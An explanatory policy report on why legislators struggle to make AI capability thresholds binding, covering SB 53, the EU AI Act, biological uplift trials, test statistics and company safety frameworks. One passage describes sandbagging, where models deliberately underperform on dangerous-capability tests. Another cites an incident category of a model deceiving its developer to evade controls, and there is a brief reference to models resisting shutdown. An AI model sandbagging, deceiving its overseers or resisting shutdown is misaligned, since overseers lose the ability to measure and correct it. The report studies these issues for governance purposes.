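# Why legislators find capability thresholds hard to write into binding AI law

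## What a capability threshold is, and what else can trigger a legal duty

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability in an artificial intelligence (AI) model at which a duty or restriction begins. For instance, a law might provide that once a model can help someone without scientific training make a biological weapon, its developer must guard the model against theft or keep it off the market. Large AI companies have adopted such rules for themselves, but legislators have repeatedly drafted capability clauses and then removed them, left the details to an agency or let developers choose the level. Legislators have, however, enacted duties to report incidents.

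*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) traces the danger of advanced models to abilities that can be used for both good and harm. For example, a model that helps scientists develop medicines might also help terrorists develop toxins. If the danger comes from what a model can do, it seems natural to write a rule that is triggered by that capability.

Most of the relevant laws and bills concern frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI models of their day. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, says they are usually singled out because nobody can readily predict what such a model will be able to do, and even its developer may not know straight after training. US statutes usually identify frontier models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. Training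 uses an enormous set of data to adjust an enormous set of numbers inside the model, and every adjustment takes arithmetic. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likens the count to the distance a car has travelled, as opposed to its speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 processor performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, one processor would need more than half a million weeks to reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations.

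A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. Testers might give the model a virology exam and compare its score with experts' scores, or ask it to find flaws in software. A more demanding test measures uplift, which is how much better a person performs a harmful task with the model than with other available tools.

Companies use these tests in safety frameworks, which are developers' own documents that set capability thresholds and commit them to certain steps when a model reaches one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a framework. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), crossing a threshold typically leads to stronger security and tighter controls on release. Regulators have instead used training compute as a stand-in for capability.

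Any legal duty has four parts: the people it covers, the fact that triggers it, the act it requires and the penalty for not doing it. One example is the reporting duty in California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The statute's text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies the duty to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The trigger is a "critical safety incident", one of four listed events. A different trigger would make this a different law, even if the other three parts stayed the same. After an incident, the developer must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if it finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The legislative tracker BillTrack50 puts the civil penalties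 for non-compliance at up to $1 million.

### Four kinds of trigger

Many triggers are thresholds, which are common in law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at Newsom's request, defines a threshold as a rule that compares a quantity with a set value and applies more scrutiny to those above it. American businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue are exempt from certain record-keeping duties. Children's products may contain no more than 100 parts per million of lead in any part a child can reach. The lead limit is more like a capability threshold, since it depends on a laboratory test of the product and not on the size of the firm, but people agree on how to measure lead and do not yet agree on how to measure capability.

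Size is the simplest trigger for an AI law. A regulator has to prove how many operations the training used, how much the training cost, or how much revenue the company has. The developer holds the training records, though Heim and Koessler point out that the firms supplying the computing power can check the operation count without learning trade secrets. A size trigger applies well before any harm, and even before the model exists, because developers estimate compute when they budget for training. But compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and company size is an even worse guide. *The California Report* warns that headcount and similar measures can miss small firms with powerful models, such as China's DeepSeek, while covering established corporations that are only trying AI out.

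Under a capability trigger, someone has to prove that a model can perform the task the law describes. That requires a test, a pass mark, and agreement that passing shows the ability the legislature had in mind. Drafters can name the test and the score, or they can describe the ability in general words and leave the measuring to others. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, took the second approach. Its main definition covered models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to weapons of mass destruction. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* observes that nobody can be nearly as certain whether a model meets such wording as they can be about a count of operations.

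The developer normally holds the evidence of capability, because it has the model and runs the tests. Outsiders can repeat a test if they have access to the model. For outside verification, *The California Report* rates capability above compute, which outsiders can check only by monitoring the machines, but it notes that companies' terms of service often forbid independent safety research. A developer can generally measure a capability only after training, so a capability trigger can operate before release and before harm, but not in time to govern how the developer chose its training data.

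A law can also attach the duty to a judgement about risk rather than to a proxy. Risk here combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Regulators in older industries put numbers on both. Koessler and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. SB 53's definition of "catastrophic risk" puts numbers on the harm (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident) but describes the likelihood only in words, as "foreseeable and material".

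To prove such a risk, an assessor needs to know what the model can do, how many people want to misuse it, how skilled they are, what access they have to it, and how well society can defend itself. No single party holds all of that evidence. The developer, for example, knows its model and its safeguards but knows much less about terrorists. A risk trigger can in principle operate before harm occurs, but Koessler and colleagues regard current risk estimates as highly unreliable, and they add that a fixed limit gives companies a reason to produce low ones. They would use risk estimates to inform decisions and help set capability thresholds, but not as the sole basis of a strict rule.

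An incident trigger requires the regulator to show that a listed event happened, such as the theft of a model or a loss of control over it, so no forecast is needed. The first evidence is usually in the developer's logs, although victims and bystanders may have some too, and California's SB 53 provides a way for members of the public to report. The trigger usually applies only after harm has occurred. In the EU, the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 3* defines a serious incident by its result, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights. Three of California's four critical safety incidents likewise require harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. That incident requires a judgement about risk, and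 statutes usually mix the four kinds of trigger in this way.

Duties to report incidents impose a light burden, which helps explain their popularity. According to *The California Report*, regulators need not list every possible harm in advance, and companies have to report only when something goes wrong. The weakness of these duties is that incidents can go unreported. The report cites evidence of low compliance even with mandatory reporting of bad reactions to vaccines.

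### Deciding who is covered and deciding when they must act

A coverage threshold determines whom a law binds, while an action threshold determines when someone already bound by the law must do something further. Much of the confusion in arguments about AI thresholds comes from failing to distinguish the two.

California's SB 53 separates the test for which companies it covers from capability thresholds. Training compute determines who counts as a frontier developer, and annual revenue above $500 million makes that company a "large" one with extra duties. Each large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. California law therefore does refer to capability thresholds, but as action thresholds set by the developer.

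The EU AI Act uses capability to decide which general-purpose models face stricter rules. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, these are models with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those recorded in the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them once its training uses more than 10^25 operations.

An objection can matter much more for one use of a threshold than for the other. One complaint is that nobody knows a model's abilities until after training. This is a serious problem for coverage, since a company wants to know whether the law will apply before it spends the money. Heim and Koessler conclude that a first filter must rest on something easy to measure early, which for now excludes capability tests. SB 53 reflects similar concerns. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to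 update the law's coverage definitions, and it must consider whether developers can determine their status before training, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. A capability test almost inevitably fails the first criterion because it requires a trained model. The complaint has little force against an action threshold, because a company deciding whether to release a finished model can already test it.

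The complaint that compute tracks danger poorly is a very good reason not to let an operation count decide which safeguards a model needs. Heim and Koessler accept this, and defend compute only as a filter, after which closer tests determine the safeguards. If the filter catches a harmless model, the closer tests can clear it, and the developer has lost only some time to paperwork. But a dangerous model below the compute threshold never reaches those tests. *The California Report* advises against using compute alone. It says a threshold should match the purpose of the law, so a law against misuse of dangerous capabilities might well sort developers by their models' test results. It concedes, though, that nobody has settled which tests can be trusted for this.

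### One model under four triggers

Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations. Before release, the model outscores expert virologists on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. Nobody has stolen it, misused it or lost control of it.

In California, the model's training compute is a fifth below the threshold of 10^26 operations, so it is not a frontier model. The company owes no framework or transparency report for it, regardless of the company's revenue or the model's virology score. Nor would SB 53 require the company to report an accident, because that duty covers only frontier models. But the statute also counts compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Another 2.1 × 10^25 operations used to make the model better at customer service, for example, would put it over the threshold, even though its virology ability might not improve.

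In the EU, the same model exceeds the training compute threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations by a factor of eight. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* says the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, the provider must then test the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The virology result does not help trigger the presumption, but it becomes relevant afterwards, when the provider has to assess the risks.

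If a capability clause imposed duties once a model outscored experts on this test, the model would meet it as soon as the results came in. If the clause instead required that a model substantially lower barriers for non-experts, as the 2023 executive order did, lawyers could dispute whether the model met it. A high score is evidence of the model's knowledge, but it does not show that a novice would get further with the model than with a textbook and a search engine.

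Nobody can tell whether a judged-risk trigger applies until someone has assessed the risk. An assessor would want to know whether the company plans to open the model to everyone or only to vetted laboratories, and how well its safeguards hold. Under SB 53's definition, information that the public can already find in substantially similar form does not count towards catastrophic risk. Two careful assessors could disagree. Under an incident trigger, there is nothing to report until something goes wrong.

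### Five possible obstacles

Legislators often draft a capability clause but end up with one of the other triggers. Five obstacles could explain this. The tests may be too weak to support a legal penalty. Developers may control the thresholds, because they write them, run the tests and can revise both. Legislators, companies and courts may demand legal certainty, meaning that people can tell in advance what the law requires of them. A rule that fits today's models may go out of date before the legislature can amend it. Or companies may successfully lobby to have the clause removed.

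Several of these may affect the same bill, and telling them apart takes more than one kind of record. Successive versions of a bill show what changed and when. A veto message gives the governor's stated reasons, which may not be the only ones. Committee analyses, which staff prepare for legislators, describe a bill and often its amendments. For example, a California Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 lists "the collapsing of the definition of 'dangerous capabilities' into the definition of 'catastrophic risk'" among the changes that narrowed the bill. Lobbying records show who tried to influence a bill and sometimes what they asked for. If a clause disappears after a company objects to it, that is evidence of influence, but the bill's sponsors may also have wanted to remove the clause because of a drafting problem.

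## Tests for help with biological weapons: how well a dangerous capability can be measured

Biology is a good place to examine whether weak tests keep capability thresholds out of the law. Anthropic and OpenAI have both put stronger safeguards on products because of biological test results, and researchers have compared written tests with a trial in a laboratory.

Determining whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon takes five steps. Assessors start with a threat scenario, such as a student with no laboratory training trying to recreate a known virus. They cannot safely stage this, so they choose a harmless proxy task that needs similar skills. They then try to get the model to perform as well as it can on the task, which specialists call elicitation, and turn the results into a score. Finally, someone decides whether the score puts the model over the threshold. A developer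 facing a penalty could challenge any of these steps in court.

### From a threat to a task

The result depends heavily on whom the model is assumed to be helping. A model reaches OpenAI's threshold for "High" biological capability if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. Before launching ChatGPT agent, a model that browses the web and runs software for its user, the company gave seven biosafety and biosecurity experts a few hours each with a version trained not to refuse requests. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the experts thought the model would particularly help graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. Inexperienced users would still need practical skills, and some of the details the model got wrong could set even a semi-experienced person back by months.

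Developers' uplift trials also suggest that trained people gain more. In January 2024 OpenAI published a trial in which 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students worked on planning a biological threat, some with GPT-4 and some with only the internet. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, though neither gain was statistically significant. In Anthropic's 2026 tests for its Claude Mythos Preview model, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with a model's help and 0.37 with only the internet. That gain was statistically significant, but even the best plans were not fully viable.

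A law that covered only novices would leave out most of this help, but one that covered experts would need trials that are harder to run. A researcher who helped run the main novice trial, writing for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, points out that teams of experts are harder to recruit and that success in novel research is harder to define than success at an established procedure.

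The best-known proxy task is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory methods and about experiments that have gone wrong. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, which exclude explicitly hazardous material. In early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions from their own specialities, according to METR. But the test measures "risk-relevant virology knowledge rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability", according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). That report's results cover only the 107 of the test's 279 questions that need no images, so a statute that named the test would also have to specify the version.

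Similar exams can also place the same model above human experts or below them. In July 2025 OpenAI reported how ChatGPT agent had done on three written tests of practical laboratory knowledge:

| Written test | Human comparison | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| 350 questions on virology troubleshooting | 40% (human average) | Above |
| 108 questions on faulty laboratory procedures | 42% (median of 19 scientists with doctorates) | Below |
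| Questions on know-how that people normally gain by practice | 63% (80th percentile of experts with doctorates) and 80% (expert consensus) | Between the two |

Even GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, beat the human average on the virology questions. A legal threshold set at that average would have covered GPT-4o, although OpenAI did not treat it as High, while one set at the median score on faulty procedures would have excluded ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI did.

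### Why novices in a laboratory gained so little

A randomised controlled trial assigns people to groups by chance, so that differences in the results should come from the treatment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial of AI help in a physical laboratory up to that time. Their organisation, Active Site, recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 76 of them could use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone worked independently on five tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the samples did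 not know which group had produced them.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five (6.6%) without it. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an unplanned analysis and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

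This is weaker evidence of safety than the headline figures suggest. The researchers planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The result does count against very large effects, at least for the models and users tested.

Novices gained far more from AI in tests done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had novices answer questions from several biology benchmarks. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert comparison.

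Part of the gap between benchmark scores and laboratory results must come from manual skill. Participants in both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what healthy cells look like and how to handle them. Another part comes from how novices use the models. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language and include the details that matter, but a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine. Participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

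The models' own mistakes mattered too. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), by researchers from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the think tank RAND, re-examines the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks. It focuses on a task that began with a choice of materials, which participants could work out entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had asked for the right materials but only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which made lack of hands-on skill look like the main barrier. But many of the 56 had asked for several items, only some of which were right. According to the notebooks, just 29 people had used a workable combination of materials and method in their last attempt. Counting only those 29, the success rate at the bench could have been as high as 41%.

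In the transcripts, the models often gave wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The trial's results therefore partly reflect faults that developers have since fixed, and a repeat with current models could well find more uplift. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest path to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, and that inexperience therefore does little to prevent it.

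A legislator who wanted to protect against novices would have to choose between a quick written test that probably overstates the danger and a slow laboratory trial that may understate it. The trial's results also come too late to inform a release. Developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, and four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running. Money is less of a problem. METR puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, against an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test, but the trial also took four people more than a year. METR proposes running a laboratory trial about twice a year and using it to check the written tests that developers run on every model. That works if a developer can tighten the safeguards after release, but not for a model that anyone can download, because the developer cannot take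 it back.

### Getting a model's best performance

A low score may mean the model lacks the ability, or that the testers did not find it. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound, because better prompts, further training or more time could bring out abilities its tests missed. Small practical details can also affect scores. While SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent, the product apparently changed, and it began to answer after one short burst of reasoning instead of a long series of searches and calculations. It then scored below o3, an older model, on two of the tests. A regulator who had only those scores might have concluded the new model was less capable.

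Scores can also be too high. A model with web access may find the answer to a test question online, so its score reflects the search rather than the ability the testers wanted to measure. OpenAI had earlier published a score of 43% for o3 on the questions about faulty procedures. After the company did more to remove such contamination, o3's score fell below the median expert's 42%. If a statute had set its threshold at the median expert's score, o3 would have gone from above the threshold to below it without any change in the model.

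Models may also behave differently when tested. Van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models can deliberately do worse on tests of dangerous capabilities, which researchers call sandbagging. A model might do this because someone has instructed or trained it to, or because it recognises the test and has a reason to score low. Legal limits on lead in toy paint don't face this problem, because the amount of lead doesn't change when the toy is tested. Testers can make sandbagging harder to hide by training the model further on similar tasks and seeing whether its score jumps. That requires deep access to the model, which outside testers often lack, and a developer that hopes to stay below a legal threshold has little reason to look hard for sandbagging.

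### When the score is close to the line

Suppose a statutory duty applies to any model that can solve more than 25% of a certain class of tasks. Testers give a model 20 of these tasks and it solves 6, or 30%. Because 20 tasks are a small sample of the class, the model might have solved 4 (20%) or 8 (40%) of a different 20.

A 95% confidence interval shows how wide the uncertainty is. For small samples, statisticians often use Wilson's formula, in which p is the observed share, n is the number of tasks and z is 1.96:

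(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If a model solves 6 of 20 tasks (p = 0.3, n = 20), the interval runs from about 15% to 52%. The legal line lies well inside that interval, so the test cannot show whether the model is over the line. A model with a true success rate of 20% would still solve 6 or more tasks about one time in five, and one with a true rate of 35% would solve 5 or fewer about one time in four.

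On a 20-task test, the whole confidence interval falls on one side of 25% only if the model solves at most 1 task or at least 9. If it solves 2 to 8, the result doesn't settle whether its true success rate is above or below 25%. If a model solves 30% of the tasks, testers need about 290 tasks to put the whole interval above 25%. Some written tests are that long, but tests that imitate real work usually have far fewer tasks because each one takes so much effort to build and grade.

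More tasks would reduce only this source of error. The formula treats the tasks as a random sample of what matters, which they are not if the proxy was badly chosen. OpenAI warns that its published intervals can be too narrow on very small tests, because they account for variation between the model's attempts at the same question but not for all of the variation between questions.

A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. OpenAI's hacking tests give a model 12 tries at each task and count the task as solved if any of them succeeds. A model that succeeds on one try in ten would score 10% with a single attempt and about 72% with 12. Either rule can be reasonable, since a patient attacker can try again while a laboratory worker may run out of money or materials. But if a statute set a percentage without setting the number of attempts, whoever ran the test could determine the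 outcome by choosing that number.

Drafters could also write the uncertainty into the rule. If the duty applies only when the whole interval lies above 25%, the model that solved 6 of 20 tasks is not covered. If it applies unless the whole interval lies below 25%, the same model is covered. The choice determines who bears the risk of an inconclusive test, and companies have already had to make it for themselves.

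### What "cannot rule out" would mean in court

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under protections it calls AI Safety Level 3, which it had not used before. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the protections are meant to make models harder to misuse for catastrophic harm and harder to steal. They included more than 100 security controls, as well as classifiers that monitor conversations and block a narrow class of weapons-related information. Anthropic had "not yet determined" whether the model's capabilities required these protections, and it reserved the right to relax them if further tests showed that they did not. It later said it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with a basic scientific background who tried to develop such weapons.

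OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent two months later. It activated the safeguards for High biological capability while saying that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model met the definition. It reasoned that earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and that a series of small improvements could take a model past it even if no single one seemed important. OpenAI repeated the wording for GPT-5. In August 2026 it was still treating updated versions of its GPT-5.6 models as High in biology and chemistry.

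These were sensible precautions, but it is not obvious what a court would do with them. Suppose a statute required safeguards for any model that gives novices meaningful help with a biological weapon, and left the regulator to prove that a model does. In an ordinary American civil case, the regulator would have to show that this was more likely than not. A company's statement that it cannot rule something out does not establish that, because people often cannot rule out things they think unlikely. The regulator would need other evidence, and the developer would surely bring up Active Site's four successes out of 77. (There would be room to argue about the word "meaningful" as well.)

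The result reverses if the statute applies unless the developer has shown that the model is safely below the threshold. A developer that "cannot rule out" the capability is then covered by the statute. Anthropic's policy at the time already had a similar rule, which required the stronger protections if a model reached a threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it.

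If developers must prove that a model falls below the capability threshold, the threshold may cover too many models. For years developers could clear a model quickly by showing that it did worse than experts on written tests. Now that models beat experts on most of those tests, a developer may have no quick way to clear any new frontier model. The threshold would then cover nearly all of them, much as a compute threshold does, instead of picking out the dangerous ones. But if the regulator must prove that a model is above the threshold, developers benefit from testing badly, since a test that nobody runs produces no evidence. Covering too many models seems easier to accept when the duty is fairly cheap, like stronger security. A duty to keep the model off the market is much harder to justify on the basis of an inconclusive test.

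### Abilities that outgrow the tests

Models have outgrown tests outside biology too. On November 20, 2026, METR reported that capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A legislator might well find this measure attractive, because a threshold of, say, 24 hours of human work is easy to understand.

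A legal threshold based on time horizon would be hard to apply. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, but the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the test contained few tasks long enough to challenge the model (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Equal multiples of time also don't mean equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed the figures for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

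The general trend is much more reliable than the figure for any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about how long people take to do the tasks. The rate at which time horizons double changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Forecasters can use the trend, but a regulator deciding whether one company has broken the law needs the less reliable figure for a single model.

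METR's update added longer tasks and more open-ended ones, including some that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR staff who graded the designs considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Such tasks are probably closer to real research than coding problems that a computer can mark. But the score depends on the graders' opinions, and a company that disliked the result could find experts to disagree.

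Even good access to the evidence may not produce agreement. Anthropic's voluntary safety framework has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress, defined as a doubling of the earlier pace that is plausibly due to AI doing the research. In early November 2026 Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR had investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, and was giving a personal opinion. If the threshold were written into a statute, this disagreement could decide whether the company had been breaking the law.

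### Imperfect tests in other laws

One reply is that other laws often rely on imperfect tests. In England and Wales the legal limit for drivers is 35 micrograms of alcohol per 100 millilitres of breath, but the police have generally not prosecuted below 40, to allow for error in the machine. American law requires a company to produce substantial evidence that a new drug works before selling it, although clinical trials sometimes mislead. Lawmakers could likewise write AI laws that allow a margin of error or set out who has to prove what.

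The reply is good on statistical error but weaker on the doubts about the proxy task. Technicians can test a breath analyser on samples with a known amount of alcohol and work out how often it is wrong. Nobody has a reference model known to enable novices to build biological weapons, so nobody can say how often a virology exam would miss such a model. A drug trial measures the outcome doctors care about, in the kind of patients who will take the drug, but researchers cannot run an equivalent experiment in which novices try to build biological weapons.

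Government institutes have made some progress on standardising how testers work. In 2024 the UK institute now called the AI Security Institute released Inspect, free software that lets different groups run the same evaluation in the same way. That year the US standards agency NIST published voluntary draft guidance on managing the misuse of advanced models. Neither sets a score at which a model counts as dangerous. Hong and colleagues note that researchers still have no consensus on what amounts to meaningful uplift for a novice.

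Forecasters have tried to connect uplift with actual harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of Active Site's trial would go with a doubling in the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people. A legislature could use this informed guess to choose a threshold. Active Site's own result would have fallen fairly clearly below a fivefold threshold, since the top of its estimated range for a typical task was 2.62. A crude test can be good enough for models far below the threshold, but regulators would need a much better one for models close to it, which are the ones most likely to end up in court.

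## Thresholds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set and revise for themselves

Legislators who want a capability threshold can start from those that companies have published. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve developers and lists capability thresholds first among the elements they share. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the first three to adopt such policies, and all three have since revised them.

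### How a safety framework works

A safety framework ties safeguards to levels of ability in several areas of risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, since it could do serious damage before release if someone stole it or the company lost control of it.

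Company executives decide what the test results mean. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, must also approve it. At Google DeepMind, an internal governance body must approve a safety case (a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough) before broad deployment, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms.

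Outsiders have a smaller role. Anthropic must seek an external review if it publishes a heavily redacted risk report on a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research. The reviewers can publish their disagreements but cannot stop a release. Anthropic also doesn't need outside permission to change the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, the board approves it after consulting the Trust, and the company publishes the new text by the day it takes effect.

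### Different definitions of the same danger

Anthropic's main biological threshold covers AI that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then use, a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of such a background. OpenAI's High level covers models that give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) covers models that give people with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale.

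A model could meet one of these definitions but not another. Suppose a model could guide a biology graduate through making a known pathogen, but hardly anyone wanted to try. It would probably meet Anthropic's definition, which doesn't depend on how many people try. Google DeepMind's definition depends on expected harm, so an assessor would also have to estimate how many attempts there would be and how many would succeed. OpenAI's 2021 baseline doesn't account for help that people can already get from other companies' models. Anthropic uses 2023 as the baseline for a separate threshold on novel weapons.

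The companies also disagree about which dangers need a threshold. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model counts as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. Anthropic's current thresholds include none for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind has a threshold for harmful manipulation, which OpenAI's three areas don't include. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes it as covering models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings.

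A legislature could copy the structure that the companies' thresholds share, but it would have to choose for itself which dangers to cover, which people the model would be helping, and what baseline to compare that help against. It would also have to set a passing test score, because none of the companies' thresholds contains one. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

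### From fixed tests to judgement

The three companies have revised their texts at very different rates:

| Company | First version | Later versions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Eight by July 2026, including a complete rewrite in February 2026 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | One, in April 2025, with another rewrite under way by August 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Three, in February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026 |

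Anthropic's first version was the most like a statute. It set out tests in advance, required them every three months, and asked for a sixfold buffer, so that a model would stay below the threshold even if the company scaled it up substantially before the next test. A year later, Anthropic reported that it had broken its own rules in several small ways. Its latest tests had finished three days late, some had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, and in one area the tests weren't designed to establish the buffer. The company judged that none of this had made its models significantly less safe.

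In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the preset tests with a requirement to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold. It explained that preset tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the threshold required, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. It extended the interval between tests to six months because the shorter one had led to rushed work, and it dropped the fixed buffer because nobody could calculate it with confidence. These are good scientific reasons, but it is much harder for an outsider to check whether a model is "sufficiently far" from a threshold than whether a company ran a named test by a certain date.

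Thresholds that rely on judgement have also been hard to write down. In February 2026 Anthropic described its threshold for automated AI research partly as compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean twice the progress in what models can do, or twice the productivity of researchers. In Anthropic's illustration, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity might produce a much smaller gain, because they would still have to wait for computing power and experiments.

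Anthropic settled on progress in capabilities in April. By July it had to decide whether it would count if AI greatly sped up research but something else kept the overall pace the same. The company decided that it would not, and said the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had warned in a filing that it might soon cross the threshold. Ghosts in the Machine reported in *Anthropic* (2026) that the company also disclosed in that filing that it had previously noticed such an acceleration only after it happened.

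On November 10 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had published a safety assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, which concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's research. A statute would have to specify whether the threshold applies to models or to companies. If it applied to models, Anthropic could argue that it had none that crossed the threshold. If it applied to companies, the duty would begin with a forecast that only the company could make.

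### Promises that depend on rivals

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Since rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, Anthropic no longer promises this unconditionally. It now separates what it plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it will not commit to following the recommendations if other companies do not.

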